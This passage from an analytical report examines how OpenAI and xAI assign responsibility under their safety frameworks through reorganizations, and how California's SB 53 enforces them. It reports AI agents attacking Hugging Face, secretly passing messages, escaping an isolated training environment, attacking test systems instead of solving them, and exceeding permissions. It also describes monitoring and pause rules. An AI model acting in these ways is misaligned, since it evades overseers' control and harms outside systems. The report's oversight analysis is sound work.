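A spokesperson then told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" under the SAG. The SAG's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had led the group for two months. The spokesperson added that several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations now shared the preparedness work. By OpenAI's account, then, it had spread out the work sixteen months before the *Financial Times* reported the end of the team.

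In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still described a preparedness team that identified, forecast and measured dangerous capabilities. If the monthly reports stopped when the company reorganized that spring, OpenAI failed for some weeks to meet its own framework, because the 2023 text required the reports until April 15. Nobody outside the company knows whether they stopped, and insiders may not have known either. One former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

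The team then had no publicly known head for most of a year. Altman advertised the job in December 2025, and Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to fill it in February 2026.

OpenAI kept applying the framework while the team had no head. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it published the steps it was taking, including stronger safeguards and wider testing. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have made these assessments sooner, or tested more thoroughly, with a head in place.

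The wider changes came in July 2026, when Heidecke left and all the safety teams moved under Glaese, with Jain as interim head of safety systems. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ noted that this came shortly after the release of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI was keeping the post of head of preparedness. Scandinaro held that post for only a few more weeks.

### Did OpenAI disband the team?

According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI shut the team down at the end of July and gave its work on areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. The company presented this as streamlining ahead of a public share offering. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the possible consequences of self-improving AI. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that nobody seems to have lost their job.

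OpenAI disputed the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

Engadget corrected its story, now titled *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologized, and noted that Scandinaro's departure as head was understood to be the only change to the team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also leads with the denial. TNW, however, left its original article in place under a note about OpenAI's objection, and pointed out that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

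The two accounts overlap a good deal:

| Point | *Financial Times* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes |
| Who handles each subject? | Senior staff in existing teams | A research leader for each subject |
| Does Scandinaro still run it? | No | No, as Engadget understands it |
| Is the work continuing? | Yes, in several teams | Yes, under Jain |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a team. Three groups of specialists, each with its own leader and all answering to Jain, could be the Preparedness team without its head, or three small teams that share a manager. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether the specialists still meet, share their tools and computing budget, and compare results, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed any of that.

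On both accounts, though, responsibility for considering biological, cyber and self-improvement risks together has moved to a different level of the organization. Until July, it was one person's whole job. Jain now oversees the same subjects, but she also runs the rest of safety systems.

Scandinaro's move also left a gap among the seven post holders who can propose an update to the Frontier Governance Framework. The head of preparedness is one of them, and no one is publicly known to have held that post since July, so the list OpenAI published in May 2026 was probably out of date by August.

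### The Astra decisions

Days after the reported closure, OpenAI had to apply the framework to Astra, a model that might cross the framework's highest threshold. After several days of tests, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next morning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* makes clear that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

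OpenAI acted on it anyway. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slowdown as required by the framework.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider set of pauses. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

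On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The evidence for the Critical rating was fairly thorough. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had the model attack a well-protected browser, and it found a way to run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a particular file.

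OpenAI set up tests that tempted models to attack the systems around a test instead of solving it. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual protections, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI still limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security.

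So the testing went ahead, and somebody judged the results and slowed the model down. It is much harder to find out who:

| Task | Duty-holder in the April 2025 text | What OpenAI's three announcements disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Nobody named | Benchmarks and expert assessments, without naming a team |
| Judge its level | SAG | "We" could not rule out Critical, and later "we" confirmed it |
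| Recommend safeguards | SAG | A list of safeguards, with no mention of a recommendation |
| Decide on training and release | The chief executive or his designate | Pauses, restarts and a release, with no decision-maker named |
| Oversee | SSC | Nothing |

The SAG may well have done everything the framework asks of it, since OpenAI never promised to name it in an announcement. Senior people were clearly involved, as Altman, Glaese and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, all spoke to reporters in August. Altman said it was "a good time to slow down", according to TNW's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But outsiders cannot tell whether the SAG recommended the pause or leaders decided on it and told the SAG afterwards, which would matter the next time the SAG and the leaders disagreed.

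### The instruction to halt

OpenAI's actions in August are hard to reconcile with a clause in the April 2025 framework that requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical cyber level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The appendix lists security practices for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so.

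OpenAI paused the work on Astra that failed its new requirements and continued the rest. On August 28 it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, and four days later it announced that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI could defend this in two ways. It could argue that a preliminary finding did not trigger the clause and that the safeguards existed by September. Or it could argue that the controls it introduced on August 7 were the missing specification. The second reading is fair, because the clause does not require OpenAI to put the standard in the framework itself, but it is also convenient for OpenAI. A company that writes a standard on the day it needs one will be tempted to write one it can meet. It counts in OpenAI's favour that many of its own workloads failed the standard and stayed paused for weeks.

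The public record does not show who, if anyone, chose between these defences. At Anthropic, the RSO would decide this. At OpenAI, the decision presumably fell to the SAG, which oversees adherence to the framework.

It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the framework caused. OpenAI attributed it to both the Astra finding and the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. It had paused some work immediately after the attack, before it had any finding about Astra, so it might have slowed down even without the framework. The August 7 finding is better evidence of the framework's effect, because OpenAI says that Astra had no part in the attack, and the announcement and accompanying pauses followed the framework's definition of Critical.

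### A rewrite that has not appeared

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training as well as release. TNW reports that outside organisations are to help. No new version was publicly known by December 2026. OpenAI released Astra in September under the existing framework. The entries from October 7 to November 9 on its safety announcements page include an updated specification of how its models should behave but no new Preparedness Framework.

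OpenAI's practices have since changed a great deal. Its new monitoring system, described in the August 18 post, uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

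This gives particular teams authority to stop a run without waiting for the chief executive, which the April 2025 text does not. OpenAI soon needed that authority, when an agent in training got onto the live internet in September from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until October 1.

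That month the *Wall Street Journal* also reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back, and cited the decision as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards. It released other models in the same series that autumn, which suggests that it was judging the models case by case, as a safety framework is meant to ensure. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision or whether it rested on a capability threshold. The thresholds in the April 2025 framework measure what a model is able to do, whereas the reported problem with Astra was how it behaved.

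In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". When it described its safety reviews in November, it again did not name a reviewer.

OpenAI could drop these practices, or relax the 30-minute rule to three hours, without amending its framework, just as Anthropic could drop its voluntary measures. OpenAI may have a harmless reason for not yet updating the framework, since rules written during a series of incidents would probably need rewriting by spring, and the company wants outside advice. But a framework that is four months behind practice gives outsiders, including California, which has sued OpenAI, little to hold the company to.

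### One team or several

OpenAI's leaders argue that safety specialists do more good inside the research organisation. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the aim as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". TNW makes the sharper argument that a central risk team's warnings can end up filed and not acted on, because the people who write the assessments cannot change the model.

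The events of August seem to support this only weakly, because they came so soon after the reorganization. OpenAI went from test results to a public announcement and a pause within days, but the specialists were presumably the same people as in July, using tests they had built before the change. Reorganizations usually cause damage later, when someone leaves or a test goes out of date.

The period since April 2025 is a longer test, since OpenAI was already spreading the work across teams by then. In that period, the High findings in biology and cybersecurity went as the framework intended. But OpenAI also made a serious mistake by not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. According to TNW, Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. In 2023, the Preparedness team was explicitly assigned to forecast what models would soon be able to do. Spreading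 the work across teams may not have caused the underestimate, though, because Scandinaro still led the team when the attack happened, and a dedicated forecaster could have underestimated the same model.

Critics of the change make two complaints. The first is that no single team now has the whole picture, though if OpenAI's account is accurate, Jain has it, provided she has the time. The second, more specific complaint is that the company's statement named leaders only for the three categories the framework tracks. The framework also has research categories, such as a model's ability to work alone for long periods or to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy could get past its monitoring, and so weaken its ability to track every other risk. It's not obvious whether the cyber leader, the self-improvement leader,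 or someone OpenAI didn't mention would test for that combination. The 2023 duty to look for risks that nobody had listed is the one most likely to have been left without anyone responsible for it.

The other complaint is that the specialists are no longer separate from the people who want the model finished. TNW describes them as working "inside the teams shipping the product", but according to OpenAI they report to the head of safety. Nobody disputes, however, that Jain reports to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety. If the biology leader got an ambiguous result and wanted two more weeks of laboratory tests, the request would go to Jain and then, if the researchers objected, to Glaese, who would also have to answer for the delay.

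In August Glaese favored caution, telling reporters that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal". That is to her credit, but regulators, Congress and the press were watching. An ordinary launch, with a doubtful result and no recent disaster, would be a harder test of the arrangement. Some of OpenAI's staff were still uneasy. According to CTech, one source described to the *Financial Times* "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

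OpenAI has since added people who could notice problems from outside the research organisation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes deals that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the SSC's members include Paul Christiano, who has evaluated frontier models for the US government. These are serious additions, but the four firms mostly examine whether models behave as intended, and the agreements as ITPro describes them don't include anyone to check the biological tests.

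The independence complaint seems the stronger of the two, and OpenAI could address much of it without recreating the team. It could restore the monthly report in the rewritten framework and make one named post, anywhere in the company, responsible for writing it and sending it directly to the SAG and the SSC as well as to management. A biology leader who had lost an argument about two more weeks of tests could then record the disagreement in the report, and the directors would read about it before the launch.

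## When the company itself is merged or changes its legal form

After a merger, a sale or a change of legal form, every safety specialist can have the same job but work for a different company. Company law has detailed rules on which of the old company's obligations the new one must meet. These rules work well for debts, contracts and lawsuits, but they do little to carry over a voluntary safety framework.

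### What company law carries over

When two companies merge, the surviving company automatically takes on everything the other owed, and nobody has to sign anything again. If Larkfield, the invented developer, merges into a larger firm called Northgate, Northgate must pay Larkfield's electricity bill, honour its contract with the hospitals and answer the lawsuit of a customer harmed by a Larkfield model.

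If Northgate buys Larkfield's shares instead, Larkfield stays bound as before. A company also stays bound when it changes its legal form, because the law generally treats a limited liability company that becomes a corporation as the same company under different rules.

A buyer of assets, such as models and computers, generally leaves the seller's obligations behind. American courts recognize four main exceptions:

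- The buyer agreed to take on the obligations, in writing or through its conduct.
- The sale was a merger in all but name. For example, the seller's owners received shares in the buyer, and the seller then shut down.
- The buyer is really the seller under a new name, with the same owners and managers.
- The parties arranged the sale to cheat people to whom the seller owed money.

California goes further for defective products. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), its supreme court let a man who fell from a ladder sue the company that bought the ladder maker's business and kept making the same ladders. A court might reason similarly about a developer that buys another's models, but it would first have to decide whether an AI model counts as a product.

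All of these rules determine who must meet an obligation that the old company owed to somebody, but a company usually owes nobody anything under a voluntary framework. Northgate inherits a duty to the hospitals if Larkfield promised them that it would run its biological tests. If Larkfield only described the tests on its website, Northgate has no duty to run them and can change the description.

A framework's amendment rules offer little protection against a new owner. Whoever buys all the shares normally chooses the board, so requiring board approval for changes will keep a manager from rushing them through but will not stop the buyer.

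Some legal claims about a framework survive a reorganization. If Larkfield falsely told customers that it had run the tests, they may be able to pursue Northgate for the deception. If Northgate drops the tests but leaves the old page up, it is misleading people itself. Both rules give Northgate a reason to be open about dropping the tests, which it could do quickly.

Larkfield's directors could refuse to merge unless Northgate agreed to keep the framework for, say, five years. But once the merger was complete, there might be no one left on Larkfield's side to enforce the agreement, unless the agreement gave that right to an outsider. When OpenAI changed its legal form in 2025, two state attorneys general took on roughly that role.

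### OpenAI's recapitalization

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later put its business into a company that the nonprofit controlled. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed its plan after Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, intervened.

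Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised plan, the business became OpenAI Group Public Benefit Corporation and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation held only about 26% of the equity when the deal closed in October 2025, but a special class of shares gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

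The attorneys general had a say because OpenAI is a charity. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI meet a list of commitments. Bonta set out similar terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

Several of the terms protect the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI's board created in May 2024, the month the Superalignment team dissolved. Four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, led the committee, and five of OpenAI's staff experts also sat on it. It had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices and make recommendations, so Altman was helping to review his own company.

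In September 2024 the board turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In a written decision dated September 15, the board gave the SSC authority to oversee the safety of model development and release, and OpenAI announced the next day that the committee could delay a launch.

At that stage, the SSC's powers depended entirely on the board that had granted them. The 2025 deal also meant that there would be two boards, one for the Foundation and one for the company, so OpenAI could have moved the SSC to the company's board, whose directors also answer to investors. The attorneys general ruled that out, and they fixed several other points:

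| Question | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Where does the SSC sit? | On the Foundation's board, not the company's |
| Who may chair it? | A Foundation director who is not on the company's board, initially Kolter |
| Can it halt a release? | Yes, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| What does the chair see? | All company board and committee meetings, and all the safety information that the company's directors receive |
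| What notice must come before a change? | Advance notice to California of any material change to the SSC's authority, and to Delaware of significant governance changes |

OpenAI also agreed to give California at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the Foundation's special rights. The notice about the SSC's authority has no minimum period, so an email the day before might be enough.

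### Do the terms bind more firmly than the framework?

OpenAI cannot withdraw from these terms on its own, as it can from its Preparedness Framework. Leadership can amend the framework after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, but the California memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. If they disagree about what the memorandum means, a court in San Francisco decides.

The terms also give the SSC more power than the framework does. Under the framework's April 2025 text, the SSC can demand reports. OpenAI has not updated that text to mention the committee's power to stop a release, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, pointed out in September.

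The protection has some gaps. OpenAI promised that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release, and in the next sentence promised to warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The state could argue that the power to halt is permanent and that the warning applies only to lesser changes. OpenAI could argue that a promise to warn about changes would be pointless if it were not allowed to make them. The state's reading seems to fit the word "continue" better, but the question will remain uncertain until a judge rules on it.

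The Foundation's board can also give up the nonprofit's special shares, and in September nine of its ten directors also sat on the company's board. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control, so California would have three weeks to object. But the memorandum gives the state no veto, so Bonta or his successor would have to go to court to block it.

OpenAI agreed to sign a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. California receives a copy, but the public does not, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI needs the SSC's approval before each release or can go ahead unless the SSC objects. If the committee stopped meeting, releases would have to wait under the first arrangement but could continue under the second.

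The terms contain no tests or thresholds, so the SSC depends on the framework and on OpenAI's staff to determine whether a model is dangerous. If OpenAI dropped its biological tests, the SSC could block a model's release until staff had run them. But someone on the committee would have to notice that the tests were missing and be willing to delay a launch over them.

### The committee since the deal

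When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is some evidence against this. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the SSC had formally requested a delay to a model twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. He did not identify the models or give reasons, so it's hard to judge how much the delays achieved, but the SSC evidently reviews some models before release.

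The SSC's resources are more doubtful. Its members are part-time directors, and by September OpenAI had not announced any Foundation staff to help them oversee the company. Under the California terms, the Foundation can require the company to lend it employees free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about how many it reasonably needs. If the SSC has no staff, the Foundation's directors are at least partly responsible.

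They may not see oversight as the Foundation's main job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he may have meant only that it does no research of its own.

The July attack on Hugging Face raises the question of what safety information reaches the SSC. OpenAI staff noticed in May that supposedly isolated AI agents were passing messages to each other, two months before the agents' attack. On June 27 OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test that the agents were taking, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since put the SSC in charge of overseeing its investigation, but it has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about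 the earlier warnings. The chair is entitled only to the safety information that the company's directors receive, so he has no right to information that management doesn't give them.

OpenAI also had until late October 2026 to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had not done so by September. Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation now lists as a member of the SSC, was not yet a director then. His appointment meets the condition if he does not sit on the company's board.

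### xAI, X and SpaceX

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has changed hands or shape three times since it first drafted a framework, and no regulator publicly attached comparable safety conditions. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, for $33 billion in shares, according to Fortune (2026). Musk owned both.

On February 2, 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired the combined business. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion* cites Nevada records that list SpaceX as the managing member of xAI's parent, X.AI Holdings. On paper, xAI became a subsidiary, so it kept its obligations and its framework. Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026) reported that three months later Musk announced xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI.

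xAI has published at least four versions of its framework over this period:

| Date of text | Owner | Duties of "risk owners" | Numerical limits for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | xAI's own investors, before it bought X | Reduce risks, with one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control | Placeholders |
| August 2025 | The combined xAI and X | Reduce risks, with no areas listed | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; lies in fewer than half of the cases in an honesty test |
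| December 2025 | The combined xAI and X | Reduce risks, watch for incidents, audit compliance | The same |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | Reduce risks, watch for incidents | None |

The risk owners are the closest thing xAI has to named duty-holders. In the February draft, xAI (2025) planned to assign one to each main danger, so an outsider could have asked who was responsible for, say, cyberattacks. The company expected to publish an update within three months but took six. The update (xAI, 2025) no longer listed any areas of responsibility, and xAI has not identified a risk owner in any of the four texts.

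The purchase of X probably did not cause this change, which could have come from a lawyer tidying up the draft. The purchase did affect how xAI described its monitoring. The August text presents X as a place where the public can scrutinize Grok and xAI can spot problems quickly. Posts on X are a reasonable way to find out that a chatbot is flattering people or making things up, but they are much less likely to reveal that someone has used it privately to plan an attack.

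The last version before the SpaceX deal (xAI, 2025) strengthened the role of risk owners by requiring them to audit periodically whether staff were following the framework. xAI wrote that this version complied with California's new law on frontier AI, so the law probably explains the change.

The current version (xAI, 2026) took effect on June 30, almost five months after SpaceX took over. It no longer requires the risk owners to carry out audits, and refers instead to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" without assigning them to anyone. It also omits the earlier promise that employees can report non-compliance anonymously and without retaliation, although it lists "employee escalation" as one way to learn of an incident.

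The numerical limits are gone too. The limit on lying was so lenient that its removal hardly matters, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. The limit on biology and chemistry questions was more useful because xAI could have failed it, and an outsider with the right questions could have checked something similar.

The June text is stricter in some respects. xAI now promises to continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, whereas before it accepted that the benefits of a release might outweigh a bad benchmark score. It also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and treats cyberattacks as a core risk instead of relying mainly on the model's basic training to refuse criminal requests. Much of the new wording follows the EU's Code of Practice, so European rules probably shaped this version more than the new owner did.

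xAI promises more in this version but specifies less. If Grok answered one in ten of the restricted biology questions, xAI would have missed its limit under the December text. Under the June text, somebody at the company would decide whether that was acceptable, and xAI does not identify who.

### Whose framework is it now?

SpaceX does not appear to have adopted the framework. The June text never mentions SpaceX and is written in the name of xAI LLC, although Musk had announced eight weeks earlier that xAI would be dissolved. By August 12, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) listed the provider of Grok 4.6 as "SpacexAI LLC".

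The simplest explanation is that the company changed its name over the summer. If so, it is legally the same company, and the framework is still its own. But if SpacexAI LLC is a new company that received the models and staff, the framework belongs to a company that no longer makes Grok. An ordinary creditor would have a good argument that the new company is the old one under another name, because it has the same owner and managers. A safety framework has no creditors, so that argument is of little use here. SpaceX could remove the doubt by republishing the framework under the right name and stating in it that the parent company will respect it.

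The change of ownership may have made less difference than it would at another developer. Musk ran xAI and runs SpaceX, so he probably still has the final word on a release. The reorganization that followed may matter more. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that on February 11 Musk divided xAI into four areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and a software business run by AI agents. None of them is for safety. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". The risk owners may work in these areas or in a legal or security department, but the public can't see where they work or how many there are.

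### The four tests

The SSC comes through its reorganization better than xAI's risk owners come through theirs:

| Test | OpenAI's SSC | xAI's risk owners |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder | The SSC, with Kolter as chair | The role still exists, with nobody named |
| Same decision right | Yes, and now harder to withdraw | No power to stop a release in any version |
| Staff and compute | Part-time directors, no dedicated staff announced, a right to borrow employees | Unpublished |
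| Someone who would notice | Two attorneys general, whom OpenAI must keep informed | Unspecified compliance reviewers |

The attorneys general would certainly notice if OpenAI abolished the SSC, but they would have more trouble telling if it had stopped reading its papers. OpenAI has agreed to make senior executives available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and Foundation directors twice a year, so his staff could at least ask Kolter's colleagues which models the SSC had reviewed.

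Investors are the outsiders most likely to ask questions at xAI. Before SpaceX's planned share offering, former OpenAI staff wrote to investors about "unpriced risks" from xAI, including its safety record, according to an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode. Investors can insist on answers before they buy, but they have less influence afterwards, particularly in a company that Musk controls.

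OpenAI's strongest protections against a change of legal form came from the attorneys general. They secured the SSC's place on the Foundation's board, the independence of its chair, the chair's access to information and the state's right to a warning. The power to delay a release came from OpenAI's own board in 2024, and the attorneys general made it harder to remove. The remaining protections, including the thresholds, the reports on each model and the Safety Advisory Group's review, are in the framework, which OpenAI can still change on its own.

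xAI's risk owners, numerical limits and audits all came from its own framework, and only the risk owners are left. Some of its newer promises follow rules in California and Europe, which apply whether or not anyone buys the company.

Jennings and Bonta could negotiate with OpenAI because its business had developed inside a charity. They would not have had the same grounds to intervene at xAI or most other developers. Competition authorities can review the sale of an ordinary company, but they mainly ask whether it would raise prices or shut out rivals. A buyer that planned to drop the biological tests would have no reason to tell them.

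## Laws that hold a company to its framework, and how a breach comes to light

California could ask Larkfield's buyer about the biological tests, although competition authorities would not. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to any company that trains a large enough model, regardless of who owns it. The European Union imposes comparable duties, and New York's begin in January 2027. These laws make parts of a frontier safety framework legally binding, although their drafters probably did not have reorganizations in mind.

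### Whom California's law covers

SB 53 puts its main duties on a "large frontier developer". According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a company is one if it meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning.
- Together with its affiliates, it had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

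Affiliates include parents, subsidiaries and companies with the same owner, so a takeover can bring a developer under the law. Suppose Northgate, which earned $3 billion last year, buys the shares of Larkfield, which earned $200 million. Larkfield now counts as large and must publish a framework and comply with it, even if its old one was voluntary.

The law covers a sale of assets less well. If Northgate buys only the models and hires the staff, it has not trained those models, so on a literal reading it may not be a frontier developer. Fine-tuning one of them might change that, because the count includes the original training run, but Northgate could argue that someone else did that run. The old Larkfield still meets the first condition but has no models left to test. The gap would matter only for a buyer that had never trained a frontier model, and courts must interpret the law liberally,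 but a careful buyer's lawyers would notice it.

The law requires whichever SpaceX company trains Grok to have a framework that applies to that company, and SpaceX's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. If SpacexAI LLC turns out to be a new company, it can't rely on a framework that xAI LLC published for its own models.

### What the company has to do

Besides publishing a framework and complying with it, a large frontier developer has several duties with deadlines:

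| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Review the framework and update it as appropriate | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new model, summarizing the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | By the day of release |
| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
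| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and, ninth on the list, "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

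That ninth item is all that SB 53 requires about duty-holders. A company must describe some governance practices, but it need not name an officer, committee or team, or promise anyone the power to stop a release. Google DeepMind's phrase "appropriate governance function" would probably meet the requirement. The law also sets no minimum strictness for thresholds, so it mostly holds a company to the promises it chose to make.

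SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

A company that breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it, or fails to publish or report what the law requires can face a civil penalty. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which reproduces the penalty section, gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is much less. The fine is a weak deterrent unless a court counts many violations, and the statute doesn't define how to count them. Companies might be deterred more by the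 embarrassment of being the first to pay it.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill's supporters addressed opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. An auditor would have been the most likely person to ask each year who was doing the tests. The supporters also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

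### Is dissolving a team a change, a breach or neither?

The answer depends heavily on the wording of the framework. Suppose that Larkfield closes its Evaluations team in March and releases a new model in April without any biological tests:

| Larkfield's framework | When the team closes | When the untested model is released |
|---|---|---|
| "We test every model for biological risks." | No breach | Breach |
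| "The Evaluations team tests every model for biological risks." | Probably no breach | Breach |
| "We maintain an Evaluations team, which tests every model for biological risks." | Breach | Another breach |

Under the middle wording, Larkfield would also depart from its text if other staff ran the tests properly in April. But the penalty depends on severity, and the attorney general seems very unlikely to sue because the wrong department ran competent tests.

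Closing the team is probably not a material change either. The 30-day rule applies when a company modifies its framework, which the statute defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols". Larkfield has changed its organization but not the document. The state could argue that a company modifies an organizational protocol in practice when it stops following it, but the word "documented" makes this hard to argue, and the duty to comply already covers a failure to follow the protocol.

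The 30 days start when Larkfield edits the text. If it deletes the promise to run biological tests, the change is plainly material. Replacing "the Evaluations team" with "we" is harder to classify. It removes the only duty-holder whom outsiders could ask about, but a lawyer could call it tidying because no test or threshold has changed. OpenAI made a similar edit in 2025, before SB 53 existed, when it removed mention of the Preparedness team from its framework and left this out of the change log. Today OpenAI would have to decide whether such an edit was material and, if it was, publish a reason for it. No court is known to have ruled on what "material" means in SB 53.

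The ban on misleading statements may be the most useful rule in the weeks between the closure and the next release. If Larkfield's website still describes an Evaluations team that closed in March, the company is making a false statement about how it implements its framework. The state would have to show that the statement was material. Larkfield might say it was an honest oversight, but that would be much less believable after three months than after a week.

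A company can usually dissolve a team without immediately breaking California's law. That is sensible, because legislators should not stop companies from reorganizing, but it means the state has nothing to enforce when a mistake would be easiest to fix.

An early dispute shows how hard it can be to establish a breach even after a release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that it needed safeguards OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI denied any breach. It said its framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company that interprets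 its own ambiguous rule has a considerable advantage over a regulator, particularly if the people who wrote the rule have since moved to other jobs.

### Europe's rules on who is responsible

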